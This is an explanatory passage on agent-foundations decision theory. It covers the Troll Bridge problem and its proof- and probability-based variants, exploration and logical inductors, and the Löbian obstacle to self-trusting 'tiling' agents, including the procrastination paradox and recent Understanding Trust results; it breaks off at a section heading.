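The example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* is Troll Bridge without the troll and with different payoffs. One act has a payoff of 5, and the other has a payoff of 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. Subtracting 5 from each payoff and doubling the result gives the payoffs of Troll Bridge.

Eisenstat built the example to refute a MIRI workshop conjecture that its supporters called the "trolljecture". Roughly, it held that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B is what would happen if A were true. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version based on a measure of distance between statements, but an update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too.

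The example also works if the agent searches only proofs of up to n characters. PA can then prove both figures for crossing, because simulating the agent within PA proves that it stays, and from this it follows that crossing implies anything. The length of the proof that crossing is bad grows only logarithmically with n, while every proof that crossing is good is longer than n. Choosing the figure with the shorter proof therefore gives the wrong one, and a longer search increases the difference in length.

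### Why the refusal is defensible and the reasoning is not

The proof-based agent's refusal to cross is understandable, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, PA cannot prove its own consistency, and the agent acts only on what it can prove. Giving the agent the stronger theory PA+1 would help against this troll, but a troll that checked PA+1 for consistency would stop it in the same way.

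Demski objects that the agent stays because it is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. One would expect the agent to be unsure what would happen.

Eisenstat traces the error to step 2, which infers from "the agent crosses" that its proof search succeeded. The search causes the act, so this step reasons backward from effect to cause. The inference is valid, and an observer who saw the agent step onto the bridge would be right to conclude that something had gone wrong with PA. But someone who asks what would happen if the agent crossed does not usually mean to change the facts that led to the choice. Causal models avoid this backward inference by cutting the act off from its causes, but Eisenstat notes that logic has no good equivalent.

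### The probabilistic agent refuses too

An agent that weighs risks should be able to do better. It can't be sure its logic is consistent, but it can judge an inconsistency unlikely and cross anyway.

Suppose that the agent's probabilities respect logic, which means that every sentence PA refutes has probability 0. Let every other sentence have a positive probability. The agent follows these rules:

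1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the act with the higher conditional expected utility. If there is a tie, stay.

The first two rules are a version of the chicken rule. They cover the cases where computing the conditional expected utility of an act would require dividing by zero. The troll now blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of rule 1.

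As before, let X be "cross → U = −10":

1. Suppose that X has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crossed because of either rule 1 or rule 3.
3. It cannot have been rule 3. That rule applies only if both acts have positive probability. Since X has a proof, crossing with any utility other than −10 has probability 0, so the conditional expected utility of crossing is −10. The conditional expected utility of staying is 0, so rule 3 would have made the agent stay.
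4. So the agent crossed because of rule 1, and the troll blew up the bridge.
5. Therefore, if X has a proof, X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent is certain of whatever PA proves, so it values crossing at −10 and does not cross. Rule 1 does not apply. It would apply only if PA proved that the agent will not cross, and PA would then also prove that rule 1 makes the agent cross.

An agent with these beliefs might assign probabilities like this:

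| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent stays and U = 0 | 0.999999 |
| The agent crosses because of rule 1 and U = −10 | 0.000001 |
| The agent crosses because crossing looks best and U = 10 | 0 |

The agent thinks rule 1 is very unlikely to apply, but it assigns zero probability to crossing for a good reason. Conditional on crossing, it is therefore certain of an explosion.

The agent refuses to cross however small the loss from an explosion is. Suppose the loss is only 0.000001. The same proof shows that crossing gives −0.000001, which is still less than 0, so the agent gives up a possible 10 to avoid losing a millionth. An agent that weighed the risk would cross even if it were 99.9999% sure of an explosion, because the remaining chance of gaining 10 is worth about ten times the expected loss.

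Conditional probability prevents this kind of error when an implication is merely probable, but not when it is certain. If "cross → U = −10" has probability 1 and crossing has positive probability, then U = −10 also has probability 1 given crossing. An agent that is certain of everything it proves therefore can't distinguish a proved implication from a conditional probability of 1.

### Does the result depend on details of the agent?

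The self-fulfilling argument may depend on what the agent does when it has no reason to prefer either act. A commenter noted that the argument against the proof-based agent fails if the agent's last rule is "otherwise, cross", because the agent could then cross without having proved anything, so its crossing would not imply that PA is inconsistent.

Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default act, since nobody knows how to choose the right default in advance. The troll can also adapt by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer seems to think that it controls PA, but is still certain that crossing would be a disaster. The commenter also described a more thorough agent that compares every provable figure for both acts. Its default never matters, because it can always prove that staying gives 0. The commenter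 first thought this agent escaped the proof, but later agreed that the proof works against it.

The probabilistic agent stays when there is a tie. Demski suggests a similar change to the troll for an agent that crosses when there is a tie, but this seems unnecessary because if X has a proof, crossing is worth −10 and staying is worth 0, so there is no tie.

A more serious doubt is about the assumption that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski claims that the agent needs only to respect the proofs it finds and eventually to find this one. Andrew Sauer, a reader, objected that both readings of □X cause problems. If □X means "X has a proof in PA", an agent that has not found the proof might still cross because crossing looks good, in which case □X → X fails. If □X instead means "the agent's search finds a proof of X", the search covers only finitely many sentences,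 and Löb's theorem does not seem to apply. Demski answered that Critch's version of the theorem for limited searches makes the second reading workable, but acknowledged that it needs further assumptions, since a limited search might miss the proof.

### The comparison with the smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is a standard problem for evidential decision theory. In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. Someone who enjoys smoking therefore loses nothing by it, but smoking is evidence of the lesion, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend not smoking. Demski finds the same structure in Troll Bridge:

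| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Possible hidden fault | A lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| Act that the fault leads to | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm that the fault causes | Cancer | An explosion |
| Why the agent refuses | Smoking is evidence of the lesion | Crossing implies the inconsistency |

The evidential agent and the proof-based agent both evaluate an act as if they had observed it, by adding it to what they know and working out what follows. Demski therefore regards proof-based decision theory as essentially a version of evidential decision theory.

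Demski is dissatisfied with the usual smoking lesion problem and calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In the usual problem, the correlation between smoking and the lesion is assumed, whereas in Troll Bridge the agent derives the link between crossing and disaster from its own code. That link holds only because the agent would act on it.

### Is it sane to refuse?

Some readers thought the agent was reasoning well. Gurkenglas restated the proof-based agent's argument in ordinary language. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up, and the agent had better not cross.

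Demski answered with an example from chess. Suppose that putting your queen in danger lets you force checkmate in four moves. You might reason that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would spoil the checkmate, and that you would therefore spoil it too. But you first have to work out what the move leads to, without assuming that making it shows you are a poor player. Otherwise you may reject a good move as foolish when the only reason it looks foolish is that you avoid it.

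Gurkenglas replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to be careful with moves that would tempt a weak player. Demski agreed that expecting to play badly after a foolish-looking move is a mistake only if that expectation is the whole reason the move looks foolish.

The discussion led Demski to separate the two agents. The proof-based agent can't know that crossing is safe and never takes risks, so it has an independent reason to think that it would cross only if something were wrong. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it can cross as a calculated risk, and nothing suggests that crossing would be foolish before it finds the proof. Its certainty of disaster rests entirely on what it would do if it had a proof of disaster. The probabilistic version is therefore the stronger case against the agent's reasoning.

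Some supporters of proof-based decision theory reject the criticism. They accept that the agent's act can control whether PA is consistent, and so they consider the troll unfair. Demski considers this the central disagreement, since anyone who accepts that kind of control will see nothing wrong with the agent's argument. Another commenter proposed that the agent's conditionals are correct for an observer but wrong for the agent while it is deciding. This seems right, and Demski agreed. An observer wants to know what crossing would reveal about the agent, whereas the agent is trying to work out what it would bring about by crossing.

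### Could the agent stop thinking in time?

Another reader suggested that a sensible agent would judge itself fairly reasonable, decide to cross, and then stop thinking. Demski objected that someone has to specify when the agent should stop. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, before it finds the proof. But a logical inductor needs time to form good beliefs, so an agent that stops early may act on nonsensical ones.

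The reader then proposed letting the agent return to an earlier state of belief when it regrets a line of thought. If it returned to exactly the same state, it would think the same thoughts again, so it must keep some record of what to avoid. But it might work out from that record what it was trying to forget.

### Exploration does not show that the bridge is safe

Exploration solves the five-and-ten problem, and it might seem to solve the bridge problem too, since the agent would only need to cross once to discover that the bridge holds.

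Demski argues that the troll should count exploration as a dumb reason too, because a series of small changes leads from the chicken rule to exploration:

1. If you prove that you will not take an act, take it.
2. If an act has probability 0, take it.
3. If an act has a probability below ε, take it.
4. Take each act at random with probability ε.

The first two rules are equivalent if the sentences with probability 0 are exactly those that the agent's logic refutes. The third extends the second to acts that are very unlikely, where probabilities conditional on the act are defined but probably unreliable. The third uses the agent's own probabilities, while the fourth gets its randomness from outside the agent. All four serve similar purposes, since the chicken rule makes it logically possible for the agent to take each act and exploration gives the agent experience of each act.

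So consider an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly and explores in a small share of rounds by flipping a coin to decide whether to cross. In other rounds, it follows the same rules as the previous probabilistic agent, except that it breaks ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent. The proof hardly changes:

1. Suppose that, for a given round, "cross → U = −10" has a proof and the agent crosses.
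2. The agent did not cross because crossing looked better, since it valued crossing at −10 and staying at 0.
3. So it crossed either because it was exploring or because crossing had probability 0, which Demski treats as a sign that PA is inconsistent. In both cases the bridge blows up.
4. So a proof of the sentence would make it true, and by Löb's theorem it has a proof.

In the self-destruction offer, a small random chance of declining broke the loop because declining gives 0 whatever the agent had proved. Here, the bridge blows up when the agent crosses at random, so exploration confirms the agent's low estimate for crossing. If the agent explores in 1% of rounds and crosses in half of those, it loses an average of 0.05 per round. If it also crossed whenever it was not exploring and the troll stuck to its rule, it would average 9.85.

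### Would a logical inductor stop crossing?

Demski also claims that an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time and apparently learning that crossing is safe, then find the proof and never cross again except to explore. Its record of safe crossings does not contradict the proof, because the sentence it proves is only about the current round and later ones, when it stops crossing.

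*Troll Bridge* leaves out the proof of this claim. Demski had earlier sketched one for a similar agent, writing as abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. That agent first runs the inductor for a short time, f(n), and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy. The policy specifies how to act on the inductor's beliefs after the longer time n. Staying pays 5, a safe crossing pays 10, and an explosion pays 0. In outline:

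1. Suppose that by time f(n) the inductor has a proof that crossing in round n gives 0, and that the agent crosses in that round.
2. If n is large enough, the inductor's expectations at time f(n) approximately match what it has proved. The chosen policy is therefore to stay.
3. So the agent crossed only because it was exploring, and the bridge blew up.
4. For every large enough n, a proof that crossing gives 0 would therefore make it true. By an application of Löb's theorem, the agent concludes that crossing gives 0 in all those rounds.

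Choosing the policy earlier only delays this, because the inductor eventually finds the proof as long as f(n) keeps growing. But abramdemski had not checked the sketch in detail.

Paul Christiano did not believe the argument. He thought the phrase "large enough" and Löb's theorem both needed very careful handling. As a test, he proposed asking what happens when a trader with 90% of the market's initial money strongly favors crossing and tries to make the agent cross.

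Demski's answer depends on how the inductor handles proofs. In one variant, the price of a sentence jumps to 1 as soon as the sentence has a proof. If the list of theorems included "crossing is bad", the wealthy trader would lose its influence immediately, so step 2 would hold. In the standard inductor, the price of a proved sentence approaches 1 quickly instead of jumping there. Demski expected the same result in this case but admitted that the difference might block the proof.

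*Passing Troll Bridge* later reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. The variant with jumping prices probably ends up refusing to cross. The standard inductor has an unexpected loophole, again related to Löb's theorem, that appears to let it end up refusing too. The same loophole might also bring back ordinary spurious proofs. The claim about long-successful agents is therefore well supported for the variant with jumping prices. For the standard inductor, the evidence suggests only that refusal is possible.

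### Why an agent without logic is not a true example

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns from rewards which actions lead to good results. A typical one explores but doesn't prove anything about itself. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever such a learner explores by crossing, the learner may never find out that crossing can be good.

Demski does not count this as a case of Troll Bridge, because the result depends on the learner's initial expectations. If the learner starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses, gets 10, and keeps crossing. In a true case, the agent refuses to cross, no matter what it believed at the start.

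A stricter troll could also blow up the bridge unless the agent has a history of safe crossings. No learner could then get across, because it would need a safe crossing before its first one. Refusing to cross would be reasonable in this case, since crossing would hurt the agent every time. The original Troll Bridge is troubling because the logical agent could cross safely if it did so for a good reason.

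### Why a causal agent can cross

Each of these agents uses some form of the chicken rule or exploration. Demski describes this as a dilemma, because the chicken rule makes agents vulnerable to Troll Bridge, but removing it leaves them vulnerable to ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. One could either accept that Troll Bridge is too hard and that every good agent will fail it, or look for a better account of counterfactuals.

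Eisenstat also presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory. Here the term covers any theory that gives an agent separate beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently, whether or not physical causes are involved. Suppose such an agent believes it would get 10 by crossing. It could keep this belief even if it had a proof of "cross → U = −10", because the proof is about what follows from the fact that it crosses. It would then cross because crossing looked good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. So a proof that crossing is bad would not make crossing bad, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

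For a long time Demski was not convinced, because nobody could say which counterfactual beliefs are correct when the facts in question are logical. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, which Demski posted in 2021, explains the change of mind with a subjective theory of counterfactuals, which treats counterfactual beliefs the way probability theory treats ordinary ones. Probability theory requires only that a person's beliefs fit together, for instance that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. Similarly, many different counterfactual beliefs are rational on Demski's theory, and the theorist's task is to find the few rules they must obey.

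The most permissive version has one basic rule. If an agent believes that B would happen if it took act A, and it takes A, then B must happen. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual belief by taking the act. This version has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. Forced exploration would eventually make an agent press a button that destroys the world. The agent always takes the act that looks best, which may be an experiment if the information seems valuable enough to justify it.

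### Why Demski rejects the permissive version

Demski thinks this version permits too much. Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations, a bookmaker can offer it a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the agent will accept but that is certain to lose money overall. This argument also persuaded Eisenstat. It seems to lead back to evidential decision theory, which fails Troll Bridge.

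Demski's way out is to require the two kinds of expectation to agree in situations that actually arise, while letting them differ in merely hypothetical ones. Consider an agent whose expectations of both kinds are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying:

1. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agent had a proof of "cross → U = −10". Its conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10.
2. Its counterfactual expectation would stay at 10, so it would still cross, and for a good reason.
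3. The troll would do nothing, and the agent would get 10.
4. So the proof would not make its conclusion true, and the Löbian argument fails.
5. The agent therefore never finds such a proof, and its conditional expectation stays at 10.

In practice the two expectations never differ, so the bookmaker has no difference to exploit. The troll could instead punish agents whose two expectations would differ in the hypothetical case. Demski replies that such a troll would punish everyone who does not reason like an evidential agent, and evidential agents don't cross anyway. Nobody could then cross safely, so refusing to cross would not be a mistake.

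The drawback is that the agent must be disposed to act against something it has proved. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* doubted that one could trust such an agent in other situations. Demski accepted this drawback. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges has good evidence about what crossing does, and Demski would give that evidence more weight than the proof. One could also make the agent slow to believe what it proves, which can incidentally block the argument. But Demski sees no principled reason to do this, since stricter respect for proofs would normally improve the agent's beliefs.

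The subjective theory is unfinished, because Demski has not found rules that make the two kinds of expectation agree in practice without making counterfactuals follow every proof. Newcomb's problem shows the difficulty. Put $1 in the small box, let the big box hold $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and let p be the agent's probability of doing so. Two hypotheses compete for the agent's belief:

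| | Physical hypothesis | Logical hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Taking one box would give | 10p | 10 |
| Taking both would give | 1 + 10p | 1 |

If the agent takes one box and gets $10, both hypotheses fit the result, since p is now 1. But the physical hypothesis still predicts $11 for taking both boxes, while the logical hypothesis predicts $1. In a logical inductor with permissive counterfactuals, bets about taking both boxes stay open, and if most of the money is on the physical hypothesis, the price of these bets moves toward $11. Traders who bet on the logical hypothesis then lose money, although they are right. As far as Demski can tell, the agent might never learn that the logical hypothesis is correct.

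Ordinary conditional bets avoid this loss because the market refunds them when the agent does not take the act. But their prices also respond to proofs, so the Troll Bridge problem returns. Demski suggests a new kind of conditional bet, which the market would still refund but whose price would not have to follow a proof of "cross → U = −10". This would mean giving up the formula P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) even where P(A) is positive. Philosophers have questioned the formula as a definition, but mostly for conditions with probability 0. The new bets would probably need the chicken rule as well. Demski thinks the rule would do no harm here, because the agent could still cross for the right reason even if it had a proof that crossing was bad.

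## Can an agent trust its own later reasoning?

Löb's theorem can mislead an agent about a choice it is making now, as we have seen, but it causes a different problem when the agent must decide whether to leave later choices to another program or to its own later self. The agent may be unable to prove that a successor that reasons exactly as it does will choose well, even though this looks obvious. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper on "tiling" agents. A design tiles if agents with that design are willing to build, or turn into, agents with the same design, like a tile repeated across a floor.

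### The parent and its successor

Suppose a parent agent has a goal, and one of its options is to build a successor that will make the later choices. Both are satisficers that take an act only after proving, in a theory T, that the act achieves the goal. So the parent must prove that building the successor achieves the goal. It might reason like this:

1. If the successor takes an act, it has found a proof in T that the act achieves the goal.
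2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So any act the successor takes achieves the goal.

The parent can prove step 1 from the successor's code, but step 2 is a problem. Let S be the statement "this act achieves the goal". Step 2 requires □S → S (if T proves S, then S is true), and by Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if it proves S. A parent that could prove step 2 for every act could therefore prove that every act, including destroying itself, achieves the goal. If T is sound, the parent can't complete the argument, so it doesn't build the successor, even though a person who trusts T can see that the successor would be safe.

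If the parent knew which act the successor would take, it could look for a proof about that act and would not need step 2. But a parent that has already worked out all of its successor's choices has little reason to build the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to reason about the successor's acts in general, without predicting them. They call this the Vingean principle.

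The obstacle also affects agents that compare expected utilities by proof. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a version of the meliorizer in which a component called the "suggester" may propose an act with a proof that the act's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the act if the proof is valid. The expected utilities are values of a function, not material implications, so a proof that the agent will not take an act does not by itself give the act a false value.

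Anyone who trusts T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, because it either takes the fallback or has a proof that its act is no worse. The agent can't use this argument about its later self, because it would again need the principle that whatever T proves is true. If T included this principle, T would prove that every act is at least as good as the later fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

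### How the agent loses strength

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard theory of sets. Let T1 be T0 plus the principle that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same principle about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can justify building one that uses T6. After seven such steps, the resulting agent uses T0 and can't justify another step. Starting with a theory that combines all these finite levels doesn't help, because the agent must still choose one level for its successor, which leaves only finitely many steps.

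The agent also loses theorems when its successor uses a weaker theory. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new branches after each cut, and the player always wins eventually. For each height, PA proves that the player beats hydras of that height, but PA doesn't prove the general statement that the player beats hydras of every height. Adding the principle that whatever PA proves is true gives a stronger theory that does prove the general statement, because it can show that PA has a proof for every height. If a parent uses this stronger theory and builds a successor that uses PA, the successor can't prove the general statement.

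### The button that never gets pressed

It may seem that the agent should simply assume that its later reasoning is correct. Fallenstein and Soares show how this can go wrong. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some time, and it doesn't matter when. At each step, it can press the button or wait, and if it waits it will face the same choice again with the same code. It reasons:

1. Suppose I wait.
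2. At the next step, I will either press the button or have an argument that the button will still be pressed later.
3. My later arguments are correct, so the button will be pressed in both cases.
4. So I can wait.

The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC can't justify step 3, so it presses the button, which is why they describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". A good repair to the obstacle has to allow safe successors but not endless delay.

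### Partial repairs for proof-based agents

One idea is to number the theories upward, so that each theory includes the principle that whatever the next one proves is true. This fails if all the theories follow the same pattern. The theory at level 0 can show that raising every level number in one of its proofs by 1 gives a valid proof at level 1. It could then prove that its own proofs are correct, which would make it inconsistent.

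Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked this by adding a condition. The theory at level n includes the principle about level n + 1 only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Each theory can check this for any particular n but can't prove that it holds for all n, so it can't shift all its proofs upward. However, the theories also prove that set theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein later found a sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory in this sequence includes the principle about the next one only for statements that some checkable condition holds at every time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent can then justify any number of rewrites, but the principle doesn't cover statements such as "the button gets pressed at some time".

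*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* instead compares a program with its successor. A program X accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself, because no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. Someone who trusts PA can then argue that if X can't lose in one step, neither can Y, so X can't lose in two steps, so neither can Y, and so on. The argument relies on counting steps to a loss, so it suits goals that fail at a definite moment, but not the goal of eventually pressing the button, which fails only if the agent never presses it.

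*Working through a small tiling result* considers a bot that counts as good if it takes a chocolate and approves only good successors. To prove itself good, the bot would have to prove that it will never find a proof that a chocolate-refusing bot is good. An inconsistent theory would contain such a proof, so the bot would have to prove its own theory consistent. The post attributes this problem to the fact that a proof of fixed length can't guarantee the soundness of future proofs of every length. It suggests proving a claim about what happens whenever a new successor appears.

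Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, proposes letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then has to approve only particular acts that the second recommends, rather than endorse all its future judgments in advance. This avoids the obstacle by giving up full delegation. For a machine that rewrites itself, the proposal could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

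### Löb's theorem for high probabilities

In 2013, Armstrong examined whether Löb's theorem still holds if we replace "S has a proof" with "S has a high probability". The probabilistic version would be: if a system proves that Q is true whenever P(Q) is at least 1 − a, for some a below 1, then it proves Q. Armstrong's conditions for such a system resemble the three provability conditions:

1. If the system proves A, it proves that P(A) is at least 1 − a, for any a above 0.
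2. It proves that if P(A → B) is at least 1 − a and P(A) is at least 1 − b, then P(B) is at least 1 − a − b.
3. It proves that if P(A) is at least 1 − a, then "P(A) is at least 1 − a − b" has a probability as close to 1 as we like, for any b above 0.

In condition 3, the system is almost certain of its own probabilities, but only to within a margin b. This margin stops the usual proof. Suppose the system proves "if P(Q) ≥ 0.89, then Q". As in the original proof, we construct a self-referring sentence L, which here means "if P(L) ≥ 0.9, then Q". With a margin of 0.001, the argument runs:

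1. Suppose that P(L) ≥ 0.901. By condition 3, the system is almost certain that P(L) ≥ 0.9.
2. It also gives L a probability of at least 0.901, and L says that Q follows if P(L) ≥ 0.9. So P(Q) is at least about 0.9, which is above 0.89, and Q is true.
3. The system has therefore proved "if P(L) ≥ 0.901, then Q".

To finish, it would need "if P(L) ≥ 0.9, then Q", which is L itself. A smaller margin reduces the gap but never eliminates it.

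Armstrong gave a counterexample, which rules out any other proof of the probabilistic theorem. Let Q be "0 = 1", which the system can refute. By condition 1, the system proves that the probability of "0 = 1" being false is at least 0.9. If it also knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it proves that P(0 = 1) is at most 0.1. It can therefore refute "P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.5" and, because a false statement implies anything, prove "if P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.5, then 0 = 1". If the probabilistic theorem held, the system would then prove that 0 = 1. PA can't make the corresponding argument because it can't prove that "0 = 1" has no proof.

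So a consistent system that knows these sums can't reduce the margin in condition 3 to zero. The counterexample does not rule out a weaker version of the theorem, for systems that prove "if P(A) > 0, then A". Armstrong thought this version would do little harm, since almost any sentence might have some positive probability. The ordinary theorem still holds for the system's proofs, so an agent that is certain of everything it proves can still fail at Troll Bridge.

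### A system that knows its own probabilities

Armstrong was working from a design by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents the design's main rule, the reflection principle. If the system gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that the probability lies in that range. For example, if P(S) is 0.7, the system is certain that P(S) is between 0.699 and 0.701, and in any narrower range around 0.7, but it need not be certain that P(S) is exactly 0.7.

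This small uncertainty lets the system handle a sentence G that says "the probability of G is below one half":

- If P(G) were below one half, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G. P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above one half, the system would be certain that G is false. P(G) would be 0.
- So P(G) must be exactly one half. The system is certain that P(G) is extremely close to one half, but gives a probability of one half to its being slightly lower, which is what G says.

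If the system knew the exact value, it would know that G is false, and P(G) would have to be 0.

A fixed-point theorem shows that probabilities obeying the principle exist for all sentences at once, but the proof doesn't give an agent a way to compute them. Yudkowsky also noted that nobody had yet worked through how a self-modifying agent would use the system.

Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems. The principle also doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post constructed a case using the sentence G, "the probability of G is below 0.1", so P(G) is 0.1. Act A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while act B pays 5. Act A should be worth 9. But the reflection principle also allows the agent to be certain that it takes B and to give G a probability above one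 half given that it takes A. It then values A at less than 5 and takes B. Another commenter had found similar problems, and explained that the principle need not hold conditional on an act the agent doesn't take.

### Trust between agents that maximize expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Armstrong's observation to look for positive results. They say an agent trusts a later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. They study updateless agents, which choose each response by its expected utility under their initial probabilities, without updating on later observations. They present their theorems as mathematical sketches.

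Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behavior without it. If utility depends only on outward behavior, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has no later self that makes its own decisions, and no powerful agent could realistically compute its whole policy at once.

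The other theorems are about an agent that chooses each response separately, which may give it a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and someone tells it which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green is worth $2. It would do better to rewrite its other choice to green and then press green. One theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, then each of its responses looks at least as good too. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself follows directly from the assumption that it coordinates well.

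Their most detailed theorem makes the agent reason about how its later self decides. It assumes that a self-modification changes only one response, to some other observation, and can't force further self-modifications. Suppose the agent considers an act that will force it to take act b later:

1. The modification is worth exactly as much as an act that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, given that the agent will take b later anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
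2. That value is no higher than the value of the best pair of acts, one now and one later, in which the act now is not a modification.
3. The agent expects to do at least that well if its later act is the one from the best pair, even if it doesn't know which act that is. Demski and colleagues call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The agent is certain that the later act from the best pair is also the best later act when considered separately.
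5. It is also certain that its later self will take whichever act is best when considered separately. It can therefore get the value in step 3 by taking the best non-modifying act now and leaving the later choice alone.

So modifying itself is never strictly better. The agent doesn't need to prove that its later self's proofs are true, or to know which act its later self will take. Step 3 largely replaces the forbidden principle from the proof-based argument. Löb's theorem doesn't directly forbid step 3, which is about expected value instead of proof, but the agent must still have accurate or optimistic expectations about its later choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

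The agent must also have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's system might make this consistent, but it is not computable. So the theorem shows that an agent with certain beliefs would trust its later reasoning, but not that a program could have those beliefs.

### Replacing the ideal reasoner

Demski and colleagues want to use logical induction for the agent's beliefs. One difficulty is that an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. So the agent should use what it learns later whenever doing so helps.

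They illustrate this with counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid after heads. In their variation, the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor asks what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should pay only if it thinks the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should treat the coin as fair and pay. So the agent should take the evidence into account exactly when the predictor does. It's not yet clear how to make a logical inductor reason this way.

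Sentence length is another difficulty. The agent's beliefs change as it thinks, even without new observations, so a policy has to assign an act to each complete state of belief. But at any time, a sentence listing all the inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence the inductor has given a probability. Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such long sentences. *Seeking Collaborators* also mentions a limited tiling result of his for decisions based on logical induction.

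*Understanding Trust* treats self-modifications as a special class of acts that always succeed. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes these assumptions by treating every act as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens step 3. If the agent's expectation for its later choice may be too low by up to ε, a modification can look better by at most ε, because the other steps don't increase the error. The note uses the theory of bounded inductive rationality by Oesterheld and colleagues to argue that this error averages out to zero as the agent learns. The other steps also need conditions, and in one version the agent's choice in one situation must give no information about its choice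 in the other. Another version drops that condition but requires the agent to keep trying every pair of non-modifying acts, less and less often. The agent never has to try an irreversible self-modification, because it can test the outwardly identical act that leaves it unmodified. But it still has to try harmful ordinary acts, and the method doesn't work for an agent that makes only one choice.

Demski has since moved toward a more practical version of the question. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes a model for studying when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents AI progress.

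### Do people need such proofs?

Defenders of the research think the demand for proof that creates the obstacle is reasonable, even though people trust their own later judgment every day without proof, because people don't rewrite their own minds a billion times. If each of a billion rewrites had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the agent's goals, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. Ordinary human reasoning rarely justifies believing that even a single change is that safe. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence about a successor's code.

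This reply supports using proofs for some purposes, but it doesn't show that an agent must prove every later act good. Some researchers now prefer probabilistic guarantees about the whole system. But the procrastination paradox suggests that relaxing the standard of proof is not enough, since a general trust in its later arguments is enough to make the agent in that example keep putting off its task.

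Research on the obstacle began with a related suggestion, that a program should change itself only when it has a proof that the change is safe. If the changed program will approve later changes by the same rule, the proof has to cover those approvals too. Staying unchanged doesn't avoid the difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares discuss Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that this is better than continuing as it is. The machine can't prove its own theory consistent, so it can't rule out that, if left unchanged, it would derive a contradiction and use it to justify adopting the best possible policy. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying unchanged.

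### Does separating belief from proof remove the obstacle?

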